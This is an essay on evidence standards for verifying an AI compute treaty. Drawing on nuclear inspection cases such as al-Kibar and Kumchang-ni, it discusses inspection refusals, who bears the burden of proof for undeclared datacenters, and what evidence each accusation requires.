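A government, a treaty body and a military commander may properly reach different decisions from the same evidence. An intelligence service can give its own government a best guess, base it on sources it will never reveal, and revise it later. In the *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor*, one official described the date when Syria and North Korea began to cooperate as an estimate and "not court-of-law evidence". Such estimates are useful for deciding where to point a satellite or whom to question.

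A treaty finding has to persuade other governments that a state broke a particular rule. They will want evidence they can examine, and the accused state will want a chance to answer it. The standard of proof can be lower than in a criminal trial. A post in the Open Legal Blog Archive explains that international criminal courts convict only if guilt is the only reasonable inference, but that this standard doesn't bind UN commissions of inquiry or governments.

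An attack requires more certainty than a finding because it can't be undone and may destroy the evidence. The IAEA regretted that Israel had used force at al-Kibar before the agency could establish the facts. Even a correct finding may not justify action. Russia told the IAEA's Board in 2011 that Syria might have done something wrong, but that a building which no longer existed did not threaten peace.

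Governments may still treat a finding of non-compliance as permission to attack. In June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance for the first time in nearly two decades, and Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites a day later. *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* (Alvira, 2026) cites reports that Israel timed the strikes to follow the Board's resolution and used it as a justification. Alvira stresses that such a finding doesn't confirm a secret weapons programme. The IAEA looks for signs that nuclear material may have been diverted to weapons or "for purposes unknown", and does not have to prove that a weapons programme exists.

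A finding about an undeclared datacenter could be misused in the same way. If the verifier reported only that a state had failed to declare a hall, the announcement should make clear that she had not found prohibited training.

### When secrecy and refusal count

The owner's refusal to let inspectors in is evidence of guilt, and its strength depends on how often innocent owners also refuse. Suppose that 90% of guilty owners in the example and 30% of innocent owners would refuse. A guilty owner is then three times as likely to refuse as an innocent one, so a refusal raises the probability of guilt from 2% to about 6%.

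Innocent owners have many reasons to refuse inspection. Daley points out that an inspector who measures chips, links and workloads could also learn how quickly a state can assemble computing power, which sites support its armed forces and how a company organises its most valuable work. A state also has to consider what a rival with better software might extract from stored readings in ten years. He compares datacenters with biotechnology, where one tank may brew beer, make vaccines or grow a weapon, and the surrounding plant may contain trade secrets unrelated to weapons.

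Secrecy misled people about the North Korean tunnels at Kumchang-ni. In 1998 American officials suspected that a huge underground site there was part of a nuclear weapons programme. FAS's *Kumchangni* summarises South Korean reports of an isolated area with many soldiers, a high-voltage fence and an excavation large enough for a 200-megawatt reactor. One opposition politician in Seoul claimed that the site would soon produce plutonium for eight to ten weapons a year. According to the Arms Control Association, North Korea said the site was related to national security but was not nuclear.

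In March 1999, North Korea agreed to a visit in return for American steps to improve relations. Fourteen Americans spent three days at the site that May, measuring and filming all the underground areas. They found almost all the tunnels still bare rock and no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999). The United States concluded that the site held no finished or unfinished reactor or plant for extracting plutonium. Its layout was wrong for a reactor like the one at Yongbyon, though North Korea could have adapted it with substantial changes. A second team found the site unchanged a year later, according to the U.S. State Department's *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000).

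Almost everything that looked suspicious at Kumchang-ni would also fit another kind of secret military site. The reports were good reason to ask for a visit but weak evidence of a reactor. Similarly, Scher and Thiergart warn that methods for finding underground construction may not be able to tell a datacenter from other tunnels.

The visit cleared up the suspicion because a reactor needs heavy equipment and a suitable layout, and the tunnels had neither. A three-day visit to a hall of AI chips would have resolved less, because inspectors would have learned little about how the chips had been used in the preceding months. An owner who expects to remain under suspicion after a visit has less reason to allow one.

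Procedures that protect owners' secrets can make a refusal more informative. Suppose the treaty let owners cover secret equipment and kept readings in a sealed room, and as a result only 5% of innocent owners refused, compared with 90% of guilty ones. The likelihood ratio would be 18, and a refusal would raise the probability of guilt from 2% to about 27%. That would justify pressing harder, but it is far below the standard for a finding of guilt.

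Syria's refusal was of this more informative kind. It argued that it owed the IAEA nothing further because al-Kibar was a military site. The agency replied that safeguards agreements make no exception for military sites, and repeatedly offered arrangements to protect Syria's secrets. But Syria did cooperate after inspectors found uranium particles at a small research reactor. When samples did not match its first explanation, it admitted to unreported experiments and let inspectors into a plant at Homs. Their results were consistent with the new account, and the agency moved the matter to routine inspections. A state that opens one site to clear up a problem but keeps another closed for three years gives better grounds for suspicion than one that refuses everything.

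A refusal is also stronger evidence when it follows a formal demand. Bruno Pellaud, who once ran the IAEA's inspections, told Crail that the case against Syria would have had much more substance if Syria had refused a special inspection. Chaim Braun of Stanford University, writing in Nuclear Engineering International, gives two reasons why the agency never asked for one. Finding little might have made special inspections a weaker tool in future cases, and finding a lot might have caused political trouble inside Syria and in its peace talks with Israel. An AI treaty could avoid the first problem by making such demands routine, so that inspectors didn't risk their reputation on each one.

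### Who should have to explain

The strongest argument for making the owner explain an undeclared hall is that the owner has the evidence (logs, contracts and staff), while the verifier can see little more than a roof. The owner also created the gap in the records by not declaring the hall. If the verifier had to prove everything, a state's best policy would be to delete its logs as soon as inspectors asked for them. Alvira takes a similar view of nuclear inspections, arguing that after a finding of non-compliance, the state has to restore confidence by correcting the problem within a reasonable time.

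An innocent owner may be unable to prove that no prohibited training took place. Even a well-run site will have some chip-hours that its owner can't account for. At almost any large datacenter, those hours would be enough for a small prohibited run, so treating them as proof of guilt would implicate almost every owner of one.

A rival could also exploit the rule by alleging a breach to learn how a competitor's site works. Daley describes a cycle in which a state that fears spying restricts access, the missing information leaves doubt, opponents use the doubt to demand more access, and the fear of spying grows. He wants monitoring systems that reveal only whether the state is complying and that let the inspected state check what the systems have recorded. He concedes that nobody has shown this to be possible against a determined government.

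A treaty could account for both arguments by matching the burden of proof to the consequence. The owner of an undeclared hall would have to explain the work done there or else accept permanent instruments or switch off the chips. Those measures don't depend on guilt, and the state can end them by cooperating. Because a finished model can leave the building within minutes, it makes sense to impose them quickly on weaker evidence. The verifier would still have to prove a charge of forbidden training, which could lead to sanctions or worse.

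This arrangement would let some guilty states escape with monitoring instead of punishment. Leaving a hall of 100,000 chips idle would also be expensive for an innocent owner. The treaty could limit that cost by letting the owner restart the chips as soon as the instruments are in place.

### What each accusation needs

Different amounts of evidence justify an inquiry, a finding that a state failed to declare a site, and a finding that it carried out forbidden training.

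1. An inquiry needs only a reasonable suspicion. An unregistered building with the power and cooling of an AI datacenter is enough, and so is a credible informant or a large batch of chips missing from the records. The verifier can then ask the state for an explanation, order more satellite pictures and request a visit. She should do this without announcing a breach, since most of the sites she asks about may be lawful.

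2. A finding of non-declaration needs strong evidence of four things: the building holds AI chips, their number exceeds the limit, the duty to declare them had already begun, and the register doesn't list them. An inspector's count with serial numbers is the best proof of the first two. If the state keeps inspectors out, the verifier needs at least two sources that don't depend on each other, such as delivery records for the chips and satellite evidence that a building of the right size is running hot. Refusal of a visit that would have protected the owner's secrets strengthens the case. Refusal alone can't show what is in the building, although it may breach a separate duty to admit inspectors.

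3. A finding of forbidden training needs evidence of the computation itself. If the run is still going, the verifier needs recordings of training from her own instruments on servers she chose, together with a chip count that allows her to estimate the run's size. If it has finished, she needs a series of checkpoints that reproduce one another when she re-runs the training, logs that tie the work to chips in that hall and to dates after the ban began, and support from an independent source such as a member of staff. In both cases she has to show that the run exceeded the limit and had no approval. The hall's size, its secrecy, unexplained chip-hours, a single alarm from a classifier or a file of weights may each justify a closer inspection, but a verifier who has only these should not accuse the state of forbidden training.
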